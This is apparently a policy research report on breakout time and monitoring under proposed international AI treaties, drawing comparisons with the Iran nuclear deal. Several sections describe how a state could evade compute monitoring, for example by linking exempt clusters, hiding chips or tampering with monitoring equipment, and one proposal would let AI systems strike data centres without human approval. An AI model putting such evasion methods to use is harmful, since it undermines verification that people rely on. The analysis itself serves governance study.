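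E3/EU+3 and Iran's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), agreed between Iran, six powers and the European Union, set a separate schedule for the response. The commission had 15 days to settle a complaint, foreign ministers or an advisory board had another 15, and the commission had five more to consider the board's opinion. The complaining government could then notify the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and none could block their return. Hickey's *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* (2020) puts the shortest route from complaint to sanctions at 65 days. Even with the 24 days for access added, the procedure would have taken much less than a breakout time of a year.

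Governments took far longer.

| Step | Deadline in the deal | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's announcement that it would exceed the limits, to formal complaint | none | 8 months (May 2019 to January 2020) |
| Formal complaint to notice to the Security Council | 35 days | 5 years 7 months (to August 2025) |
| Notice to return of sanctions | 30 days | 30 days |

Britain, France and Germany made the formal complaint on 14 January 2020. The parties extended the talks nine days later, then extended them indefinitely on 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. The United States, which had left the deal in 2018, tried to restore the sanctions itself later in 2020. Thirteen members of the Security Council refused to accept its notice as valid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

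The three European governments notified the Council on 28 August 2025, and the UN resolutions took effect again on 27 September, according to their joint statement on the website of the German Federal Foreign Office. Their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire in October, and talks on extending it had failed (Davenport 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). They had not used this power during six years of violations, and the approaching deadline seems to have forced their decision.

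This record probably overstates how slowly governments would react to a dash for a bomb. Iran exceeded the limits openly and in steps, the United States had left the agreement first, and diplomats hoped to revive it. Iran had also stated in the agreement that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so reimposing them risked ending the deal. But a violator that moves gradually can exploit this hesitation. Five months after the complaint, Iran's breakout time had already fallen to half a year or less.

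The sanctions also did not take full effect when they legally returned. National governments had to apply them, and Britain reinstated 121 designations of people and organisations after the UN process ended, according to a government statement carried by Wired-Gov. Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions are valid, as Atlasinfo's *Iran : Téhéran refuse toute inspection des sites nucléaires endommagés* reports. In September 2026 the UN committee responsible for them was paralysed, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

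Force worked faster, but it didn't resolve the dispute either. Gulf News' *US–Iran nuclear timeline* lists an explosion at a centrifuge plant at Natanz in July 2020 and a second attack on the site on 11 April 2021, and links both to Israel. Five days after the second attack, Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, its highest level yet. The strikes of June 2025 took only twelve days, but they left Iran's highly enriched uranium unaccounted for. In The Times of Israel's *After Israeli, US strikes, Europeans hope snapback threats push Iran*, the analyst Jonathan Ruhe said that Iran was "deterred for now by the fear of being hit again". Israel and the United States struck again eight months later. The New Arab's *UN unable to inspect Iran nuclear sites after US-Israeli attacks* puts the death toll of the war that followed at at least 8,000.

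Both the sanctions and the strikes made later violations harder to detect. When the sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend an arrangement for renewed inspections reached less than three weeks earlier, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The National's *UN says IAEA lost oversight of Iran's nuclear programme after US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reports that after the strikes, inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium, centrifuges and centrifuge parts. Kossaify also reports that the IAEA referred Iran to the Security Council only in September 2026, about 15 months after inspectors lost access to the bombed sites. A strike can therefore lengthen a country's breakout time while making it harder for its rivals to tell when the next breakout begins.

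### Possible responses to an AI violation

Response time is the time governments take to decide plus the time the measure takes to work. No one appears to have published estimates of either for an AI agreement. The times below are rough assumptions based on Iran, Syria and the running examples.

| Response | Time to decide | Time to take effect | What it undoes | Breakout it could beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
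| Consultation and inspection | days | about 2 months on Iran's schedule | nothing, unless the violator gives in | covert projects that take most of a year |
| Sanctions and chip embargoes | 2 months to 6 years | days for rented chips, otherwise months or years | growth in computing power | projects that still need more chips |
| Restarting one's own development | days to weeks | weeks to months | the violator's lead, not its capability | a slow attempt to overtake |
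| Remote chip shutdown | hours to days | seconds to the length of a licence | use of chips with working controls | open runs of about a week |
| Sabotage | days to months | hours to weeks, if prepared | part or all of one training run | long runs at known sites |
| Strikes on data centres | days to 6 months | hours to weeks | chips and buildings | unfinished runs at known sites |

Consultation takes little effort and may clear up an honest mistake, but it gives the violator time. An open run on two million declared H100e would finish in seven days, half the time Iran had for the first stage of an access dispute. Shorter deadlines would help, as would a rule that suspect chips stay idle while the parties talk.

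An embargo does not affect chips that are already installed, so it would come too late to stop a hidden site that has all the chips it needs. It would do more to slow a larger project that is still adding chips. Suppose the dangerous capability takes 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the violator has two million H100e. The violator would finish in about 13 months if its stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, but would need two years if an embargo stopped all growth on the first day. An embargo would gain less time against China, which makes many of its own chips, although foreign governments could quickly cut off the chips it rents abroad. Sanctions may also persuade a government to stop. Roberts reports that the US negotiator Robert Gallucci said they were instrumental in North Korea's decisions during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s.

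A government can restart its own development without anyone's permission. If inspectors prove in month eight that the hidden site exists, a rival with two million H100e could restart within two weeks, train for one week and test for two months. It would reach the dangerous capability in month 11, at about the same time as the cheater. Restarting is what Iklé calls a restorative measure, which helps only a country that mainly fears falling behind. Whether a potential cheater would believe the threat to restart depends on what the restarting country stands to lose.

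Remote shutdown is the only response in the table that could plausibly stop a seven-day run after it has begun. It requires working controls and someone outside the country who can withhold a licence or send a signal.

Sabotage takes effect quickly only if agents or hackers gained access before the violation. Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, so after a crash they lose only the work done since the last copy. But corrupting the training data without anyone noticing could ruin the whole run. The hidden site would then have to repeat up to 145 days of training, while a party with two million H100e would have to repeat seven. The same sabotage therefore gains less time against a larger violator.

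A government can strike a data centre only if it knows the location and is willing to risk war. Even Israel, which trusted its own evidence, took about half a year to bomb Syria's secret reactor after identifying it. Replacing a destroyed data centre would take at least four months at the fastest commercial pace, and longer if the violator could not get new chips.

### What survives the loss of a data centre

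A strike or shutdown stops computation, but it doesn't erase weights that the violator has copied elsewhere. Suppose a strike destroys the hidden site 100 days into a 145-day training run. If the violator saved no copy, it must spend four months building a new site and then repeat the whole run, for a total of almost nine months. If it kept a recent copy, it needs only 45 more days of training after the new site is ready, for a total of about five and a half months.

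The problem is worse once the main run is over. Later training and testing usually need far fewer chips, so the violator may be able to finish them in an ordinary data centre. A physical response therefore has to come before the end of the main run, not just before the end of breakout. For the hidden site, the main run ends just under nine months after the first forbidden act, while breakout ends after 11. If the response takes four months, inspectors have about 4.8 months to prove the violation instead of seven. If the average wait for proof is 12 months, their chance of proving it in time falls from 44% to 33%.

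### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely more on the threat of a response than on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project to protect themselves. The responses they describe escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or power plants, and finally threats against other targets. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

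Hendrycks and colleagues argue that large AI projects are hard to protect. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost far more, and rivals could sabotage the project in the meantime. They believe that this mutual vulnerability already exists and needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, and they dismiss a moratorium without verification or the threat of force as toothless. To prevent accidental escalation, they propose that states agree on a ladder of responses in advance, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also suggest joint off-switches.

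A cyberattack could shorten decision time, because a government can order one with less political risk than an air strike. The attacks at Natanz suggest that some governments are willing to use sabotage, but they did not stop Iran from enriching uranium to a higher level. In AI, the attacker would also have to find the right project and get into its systems before the training run ended, which would be hard if the site were hidden or the run lasted seven days.

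Iklé's objection to restorative measures applies here too. A state whose project is sabotaged loses money and time but can try again, so the threat of sabotage deters much less than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues can answer that the top of their escalation ladder includes threats against things other than AI. Those threats are more punishing but less believable, because carrying them out could start a wider war.

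Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are so unpredictable that many attacks can pass for ordinary faults. Such an attack can gain time without provoking retaliation, but a victim that blames a software bug will not learn that its rival is prepared to act. A state has to make its readiness known to deter its rivals, who can then improve their defences.

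### Data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal, would deliberately make data centres easier to destroy. The United States would put almost all its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If China detected a US violation, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the US data centres, and the United States could do the same to China. The plan calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

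In Forethought's essay on the "dry tinder" problem, Tom Davidson doubts that detection would be fast enough. With the stock of chips that Plan A allows, a violator might use AI-driven research to gain a decisive advantage within days or weeks. A delay of several days could let the violator finish, or copy its weights and methods out of the data centres before the centres were destroyed. The violator might also tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses, so Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse to help with such searches.

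Destroying the chips might also take too long, because a violator could secretly disable their shutdown function, disrupt the other side's military and fly in troops to defend the data centres. Davidson suggests banning a country's military from the area around its own data centres. The arrangement becomes more complicated if a third power, such as Europe, can also build dangerous AI. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres and the United States could reach the others, the United States would have to trust China to destroy some of Europe's chips.

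Davidson worries most that a government would choose not to carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the US data centres and expect to lose its own, or it could start racing and keep them. Plan A needs each side to be willing to attack first, whereas nuclear deterrence discourages this. To prevent rapid rebuilding, the attacker would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which make up most of the physical economy in Plan A's scenario. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against controls on its exports, and the pressure against destroying much of the economy would be far greater.

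One of Plan A's authors argues that data centres near the rival are the least dangerous arrangement if the deal breaks down. The owner could not defend them, so to stop its rival from seizing them it would destroy them as it withdrew, and nobody would need to bomb them. Each country would then fall back on chips in "cold storage", a reserve that reflects the balance of power before the deal. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might succeed in defending its own, or neither might bother to destroy the other's.

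This defence answers part of the objection about speed, and it makes destruction less likely to start a war. But it does little about copied weights, and it may make China less willing to act. By Davidson's account, the US stock would be just under twice China's in 2040 under the deal, but the cold-storage reserves would give the United States ten times as many chips as China. China would therefore lose most of its relative position by carrying out the threat, while the United States would gain. The reserves are supposed to make a breakdown fair, but they make China's threat less credible than the American one.

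### Automatic responses

Governments could avoid hesitating by deciding in advance what will happen after a violation. The return of UN sanctions on Iran was partly automatic, because the Security Council had to vote to prevent it. Chip licences that expire unless someone renews them work in a similar way. To make the threat to destroy data centres credible, Davidson suggests a far more drastic step, in which highly reliable AI systems would detect a violation and bomb the data centres without human approval.

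The Iranian case shows that response time depends heavily on which step is automatic. The last stage took exactly the 30 days planned, but a government had to start it, and that took more than five years. The sanctions have also been difficult to undo. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026, any relief from UN sanctions still depended on a divided Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026).

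A false alarm does much more harm when nobody can stop the response. Suppose a monitoring system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm each day. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 3.6% over a year and 31% over ten years. If there is also a 2% chance of a real violation each year, and the system detects 95% of violations, only about a third of its alarms will be genuine.

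Governments could instead take three days to check each alarm. Let p be the chance that the alarm is genuine, q the chance that the violator finishes during the check, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of responding to a false alarm. Acting immediately is better than checking if

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C.

If the alarm comes at a random point in a seven-day run, there is a 43% chance that the run ends within three days. In that case, immediate action is worthwhile if a mistaken response would do less than about 22% as much harm as a successful violation. For a 145-day run, the chance is only 2% and the threshold falls to about 1%. Automatic destruction of data centres is therefore very hard to justify against a slow covert project. The case for it is stronger against an open run on a large stock, but it would still require more confidence in a machine's judgement than any real system justifies.

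Temporary shutdown is a better candidate for automation. If every alarm stopped the chips for three days while people investigated, false alarms at the rate above would stop them for an average of less than three hours a year. Governments could still leave decisions about strikes to people. Each shutdown would disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on AI, however, and a country planning to cheat could set off false alarms until its rivals turned off the automatic shutdown.

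## Published estimates for proposed agreements

Few proposals for an AI agreement include an estimate of breakout time. The most detailed estimate is for Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China. MIRI's draft treaty sets limits precise enough for a rough calculation, and Finke's paper considers a country that never joins. The estimates range from days to more than a decade, mostly because they involve different violators with different goals.

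### Plan A's terms

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group believes that people can slow superintelligence but cannot prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Under the deal, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Developers would publish their algorithms but could no longer train open-weight models,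 which anyone can download and run.

The pause takes full effect in early 2030. Development then resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, until AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. Development stops at that level while these systems work on making more advanced AI safe.

Plan A's schedule depends partly on breakout time. Plan A assumes that China will cheat as much as it can, and Astral Codex Ten describes a case in which 1.5% of the chips stay hidden and China uses them to develop military AI. China would then need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage, so the deal should achieve its purpose before that. The deal also should not run for many decades because it could collapse for political reasons, or better technology could make small hidden projects dangerous.

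Consumer devices offer another way around the rules. *Plan A* estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. No government could link that many devices in secret. The risk would grow if production of consumer devices doubled. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* projects that this will happen by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, well within the life of the deal. Governments could then tax ordinary chips or require designs that cannot train AI.

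### How many chips China could hide

The estimate that China might divert 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute without clear evidence is an 80% interval, and one of Plan A's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5%. The scenario has 200 million H100e in early 2029, so the interval is equivalent to 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, with a median of roughly one million. The 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten uses is slightly above this range.

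Two other figures in discussions of the plan measure different things. One branch of the scenario gives its fictional Chinese project about 500,000 H100e. A reader of the supplement on covert projects quotes a median of 1.5 million, an estimate of how much a competent project could divert. One of the plan's authors says that this estimate does not yet account for detection.

The percentages refer to the world's stock of chips when the deal begins, which is after the start of 2029. If the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 300 million about five months into 2029, and 0.5% of that is 1.5 million. The median share and the median number of chips are therefore compatible. But the scenario's project has 500,000 chips, only 0.17% of 300 million, so it is small by the authors' own estimates.

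Chip smuggling provides a rough comparison. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That is about 3.3% of the 20 million in the world at the time, more than twice the top of Plan A's range. The range could still be right, because the deal would give investigators sales records and inspection rights that they lack today, and because 660,000 would be only 0.33% of a stock of 200 million. Still, smugglers have probably already moved more computing power than the covert project has in the scenario.

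Those chips may not last long enough to matter. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, many chips smuggled in 2025 would be failing when the deal began, and a project lasting a decade would have to replace its whole stock at least once. Each replacement would give inspectors another chance to find the project.

### Why a year's work might take a decade

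One reader calculated that, in the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. When the pause begins in early 2030, the leading companies are only about a year from superintelligence. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do a year's work, especially since the deal would make nearly all new algorithms public.

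The group's answer is that the project would be short of chips. In one comment, the group estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading company had before the deal. By the fivefold rule in Davidson's "dry tinder" argument, a year's progress would then take about 11 years.

The table applies this rule to projects of different sizes. The leading company has 15 million H100e if the ratio of one to thirty refers to the scenario's project, or 45 million if it refers to the median of 1.5 million.

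| Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of 200 million | One year's work if the leader had 15 million | If the leader had 45 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 11 years | 23 years |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 7 years | 14 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 5 years | 11 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3 years | 7 years |

A breakout time of more than a decade is plausible for the scenario's project but looks too long for a project with 1.5% of the world's chips. The table also doesn't account for chips wearing out, which would slow the project, or methods leaking, which would speed it up.

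The estimate also holds only if the violator has no access to the best lawful AI. By the mid-2030s, the licensed data centres would run AI systems as good as the best human experts, and Plan A relies on monitoring to stop anyone from using them for secret research. The same reader objected that once such systems were in wide use, a covert project would have little research left to do. If the project stole a copy of one of these systems, that objection would be largely right, and the ten-year estimate would no longer apply.

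A new kind of algorithm could also shorten breakout time. Another commenter cited an estimate that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of one H100. Someone who discovered how to build a brain-like AI could therefore run many copies on the hidden chips. One of the plan's authors replied that people have long thought about such designs without success, which suggests they are hard to build. This lack of success is reasonable evidence against a breakthrough in any given year, but weaker evidence against one over a decade in which AI helps with the research.

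Published estimates also cover the chance that a covert project succeeds. One estimate is a chance of about 10% that a covert project matches top human experts undetected before 2040. Another is a chance of about 20% that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to do so and forces the other parties to respond. The higher figure covers more outcomes, including projects that other governments discover before completion. Neither figure measures how good detection would be, because a project that needs until 2043 would miss the 2040 deadline even if nobody were looking for it.

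The authors think the deal is more likely to break down than a covert project is to succeed. They estimate a 50% chance that the deal collapses or seriously degrades within ten years. A party could then use its declared chips for the rapid takeoff that Davidson fears, so Plan A's long breakout time applies only while the deal holds.

### Dismantling the chip industry

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed a stricter deal, in which the parties would destroy many of their chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need, and would disperse the engineers. The commenter guessed that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. That would be the longest open breakout time of any proposal here, because a country that left the deal would have few chips to seize.

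But a hidden stock of chips would become more valuable. One of the plan's authors imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that makes its algorithms ten to a hundred times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. The project would then need a few years to automate AI research and a few more to reach superintelligence, which implies a breakout time of roughly 15 years. Under Plan A, such a project would gain little because its rivals would have far more computing power and better AI. Once the chip industry was gone, it might have no serious competitor.

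The imagined gain of ten to a hundred times over ten years works out to 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which is at or below the lowest published estimate of algorithmic progress. A small, isolated team might well work that slowly, but one that improved threefold a year would reach a hundredfold gain in just over four years.

The commenter thought it more than 70% likely that spies would find the project, and that other governments would then bomb it. The commenter also argued that a country without large data centres, robots or automated factories would have trouble turning a superior AI into military power without anyone noticing. This difficulty would add time between obtaining the AI and gaining a decisive lead.

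### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is meant to halt AI development, possibly for decades, before systems can automate AI research. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and the parties would move existing chips into monitored facilities, where the chips could keep running existing AI. The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that year, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A training run intended to surpass existing models would therefore violate the ban long before it succeeded.

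Outside monitored facilities, the draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or they work together over any network. An evader could still secretly link thousands of exempt clusters over the internet and, if inspectors found one, claim it was not linked to any others.

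MIRI does not appear to have published a breakout time for the draft, so the times below are calculated from the draft's terms. The calculations assume that chips reach 40% of their maximum speed in a single cluster or hidden site and 20% in a network spread over the internet.

| Evader's chips | Time to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One exempt cluster of 16 H100e | 5 years | 2,500 years |
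| 1,000 exempt clusters, linked | 4 days | 5 years |
| 6,250 exempt clusters, linked | 14 hours | 9.5 months |
| One hidden site of 100,000 H100e | 7 hours | 145 days |

A single exempt cluster is harmless at today's algorithmic efficiency, although it could pass 10²² FLOP, the level above which the draft requires approval, in 18 days. The network of 6,250 clusters has as many chips as the hidden site in the running example. At the 2025 price, the chips would cost about $3.1 billion, which a large state could afford.

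MIRI examined the network route in April 2026 with a simulator based on published experiments in distributed training, and found a loophole in the original definition of a cluster, which was based only on chip speed. The revised definition also limits each exempt cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster without enough memory to hold the model it trains has to exchange data with other clusters over a slow connection.

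If a chip had as much memory as an H100 but a fifth of its speed, the original definition would allow 80 of them in an exempt cluster. The memory limit in the revised definition reduces this to 16, so an evader would need five times as many clusters for the same computing power. In MIRI's simulation, the number of clusters also rises fivefold, and the cost of the operation nearly doubles.

The additional sites could lengthen breakout considerably. Suppose an evader can set up 50 sites a day and starts training once all of them are ready. With 6,250 sites, set-up takes about four months. Training takes another 9.5 months and later work takes two, so breakout takes about 16 months. With 31,250 sites, set-up takes almost 21 months and breakout takes about 32. The pace of 50 a day is invented, but an evader who worked faster would need more technicians, any of whom might report the operation.

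No decentralised training run has come close to the necessary scale. The largest so far was about 0.1% of the size of a frontier run, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. MIRI's simulator therefore extrapolates well beyond the experiments it is based on. A state would probably prefer to train at one hidden site, and MIRI's limit on small clusters would not slow that down.

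Scher and colleagues also estimate how long partial agreements would hold back the most advanced AI. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for developers who break no rules. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much longer superintelligence would take.

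### A country that never joined

A country outside an agreement can also overtake the parties without violating anything. Finke bases the recommended four months' notice on this case. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that caps training compute, and a country outside it starts to build a data centre for a training run at the cap. Finke thinks it more likely that every country able to host such a project would join, but uses the scenario to test whether the agreement would survive a worse situation.

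The signatories in this scenario cannot shut down one another's chips, and they stay in the agreement mainly because leaving would hurt their reputations. They also cannot reliably prevent or predict the outsider's purchases. Their protection is the right to withdraw and resume development.

Finke derived the four months from construction times, which don't include training. Suppose the cap is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the outsider builds a site with 100,000 H100e, like the one in the running example. The outsider catches up with the signatories after almost 11 months. A signatory with two million H100e needs just over six months in total, for four months' notice, a week of training and two months of later work. The signatory would stay ahead if it detected the construction and gave notice within about four and a half months.

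If the outsider built a gigawatt site over 12 months instead, the signatory would have about eight months to notice. A longer notice period would leave less time for this. With a year's notice, the signatory would fall behind the smaller site even if it detected construction on the first day. Finke found that four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey, so negotiators might have to accept less notice than they are used to.

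A government that fears the capability itself would do better to press the outsider to join or to stop building. Banning chip exports would also help, since the case depends on the outsider obtaining chips.

### Why the estimates differ

The table compares the main cases. Times marked with an asterisk are calculated from the proposal's terms and the running example, and the others come from the people who made or discussed the proposal.

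| Proposal and case | End point | Starting capability | Hidden compute | Breakout time | Detection assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, covert project | Decisive advantage | About a year before superintelligence | 500,000 H100e in the scenario, up to 1.5% of chips in Astral Codex Ten's account | More than 10 years | Diversion leaves no clear proof, but later discovery is likely |
| Plan A, collapse of the deal | End of the takeoff | Just before AI takes over AI research | None, because the violator uses declared chips | About 2 weeks in 2033, a day or less in 2040 | A response may take several days |
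| Dismantled chip industry, covert project | Superintelligence | AI of about 2030 | 100,000 chips | Roughly 15 years | A commenter's guess of over 70% that spies find it |
| MIRI's draft, network of small clusters | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then testing | AI of about 2025 | 100,000 H100e | 16 months, or 32 under the memory rule* | MIRI thinks secrecy highly unlikely |
| MIRI's draft, open breakout | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then testing | AI of about 2025 | None, because the violator uses two million declared H100e | 1 week of training and 2 months of testing* | Inspectors notice almost at once |
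| Finke, outsider | Level with the signatories | Far behind | None, because the outsider may build openly | 11 months for 100,000 H100e* | Signatories notice construction in time to withdraw |

The number of chips explains much of the difference. A run that takes 100,000 H100e about five months takes two million declared H100e a week. In Plan A, breakout takes more than ten years with a small hidden stock of chips and two weeks or less with the entire declared stock.

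The estimates depend just as much on the end point. The times for MIRI's draft assume that a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, while the Plan A estimates include the research needed to go from the AI of 2030 to superintelligence. If the same evader under MIRI's draft also had to make its algorithms a hundred times as efficient, and tripled their efficiency each year, it would need about four more years. Overtaking a rival can take much less time than reaching superintelligence, as in Gan's example with a catch-up time of 12 months.

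The estimates also measure from different starting points. Plan A assumes that the violator diverts chips for a year before the deal begins, so most of its set-up time has passed by the deal's first day. The calculation for MIRI's network starts when the evader begins to set up its sites, which adds four to 21 months. An evader that prepared the sites before the treaty took effect would need about 11 and a half months under either definition of a cluster.

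These differences affect how good detection has to be. If inspectors took four years on average to prove a violation, as the nuclear record loosely suggests, and governments needed four months to respond, they would have about a 91% chance of stopping a ten-year project in time, but only a 22% chance of stopping a 16-month project. A network of 6,250 sites would probably be much easier to find than a single hidden building, so the chance of stopping it should be higher.

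## How much monitoring deters cheating, and for how long

The chance that other governments will stop a cheater also affects whether anyone tries to cheat. Research on verification often does not address this effect. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and do not specify what response would deter a violation. Gan models two rival countries that pause AI development, and works out how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable and how much the countries would agree to pay for. As the pause goes on, the amount needed rises until it exceeds the amount they would pay for, after 18.9 months in the main example.

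Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, released the model in November 2026 as a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and reports checking all the output. Readers can reproduce the main formulas by hand, but the catch-up times come from simulations that are harder to check.

The inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements. Several come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the US lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It also supposes, "for the sake of example", that AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything, and that there would be a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if developers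 went at full speed.

### Why a six-month lead lasts a year

In Gan's model the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Each month, learning closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a steady pace, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) ÷ δ months,

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from research at the moment the leader stops.

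Suppose the follower's own research closes 3.4% of the original gap each month and learning closes 13% of the remaining gap. At first the follower closes almost 17% of the gap a month, so at that pace it is six months behind. But after six months 31% of the gap is left, because learning slows as the gap shrinks and now closes only about 4% of the original gap a month. The follower needs another six months to close the rest.

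Gan's full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI improves. In the model, about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from learning. Nobody has measured this share, and it is sensitive to the size of the lead. In the simpler version, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead 58%.

The calibration also makes the follower's own research very weak, equal to what 1.7% of the leader's computing power could do. This looks low for China, which by ChinaTalk's estimate has about a fifth as much computing power as the United States. If China can do more research on its own, it would catch up sooner than in the model.

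### What each country gains and loses

In Gan's model, surviving is worth 1 to each country and full control over the future is worth another 4. The two countries split that control equally unless one of them wins. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
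|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: both countries pause | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| T: it cheats and the rival does not respond in time | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| R: both countries race | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S: it keeps pausing while the rival cheats | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a mutual pause, worth 2.5 to each, to a race, worth 1.0 to each. But without monitoring, both race, because each does better by developing AI whatever the other does. A country that develops AI gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other also develops it.

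### The two limits on monitoring

Monitoring can change this result. The countries choose a level of monitoring that would produce m findings a month on average if one of them cheated, and each pays η × m for it in advance. A country that cheats is caught within the response window w with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The rival then restarts its own development, and both end up in a race. Cheating doesn't pay if

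e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R ≤ C.

The payment for monitoring is the same either way, so it drops out. Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters:

m ≥ ξ ÷ w, where ξ = ln((T − R) ÷ (C − R)).

With the payoffs above, ξ is ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or 0.383. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average.

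The other limit is consent. A country will join only if the pause is still worth more than a race after it has paid for monitoring, so

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ η.

Gan sets η at 27. Neither country will then pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month, an average wait of 18 months. Some level of monitoring satisfies both limits only if

w ≥ ξ × η ÷ (C − R) = 0.383 × 27 ÷ 1.5 = 6.89 months.

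Gan defines the critical window as the shortest response window at which monitoring that would deter cheating costs no more than the agreement is worth to the countries.

### Why time runs out

During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to close the same gap, so its catch-up time is shorter. In the main example, the leader can restart immediately, so the response window equals the catch-up time.

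| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Longest average wait for a finding that still deters | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 months | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. By month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but after paying for it, each country would get only 0.70 from the pause, compared with 1.0 from a race. The visible gap between the two countries' AI does not change in that time, so neither country could tell from it that the agreement is weakening.

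A fixed standard for detection would also fail, because the window shrinks over time. An agreement might require inspectors to detect cheating within a year, which matches the window on the first day. By month 12, the window is only 8.61 months. If the follower started cheating then and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met the standard but missed the window.

In Gan's model, the follower cheats by secretly resuming its normal national programme with all the computing power it has built up. The shrinking window therefore applies best to a country that misuses its declared data centres, not to a hidden site with a fixed number of chips. If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the window in the model would stop shrinking, which is another argument for a freeze.

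### What changes the date

Gan varies several inputs one at a time.

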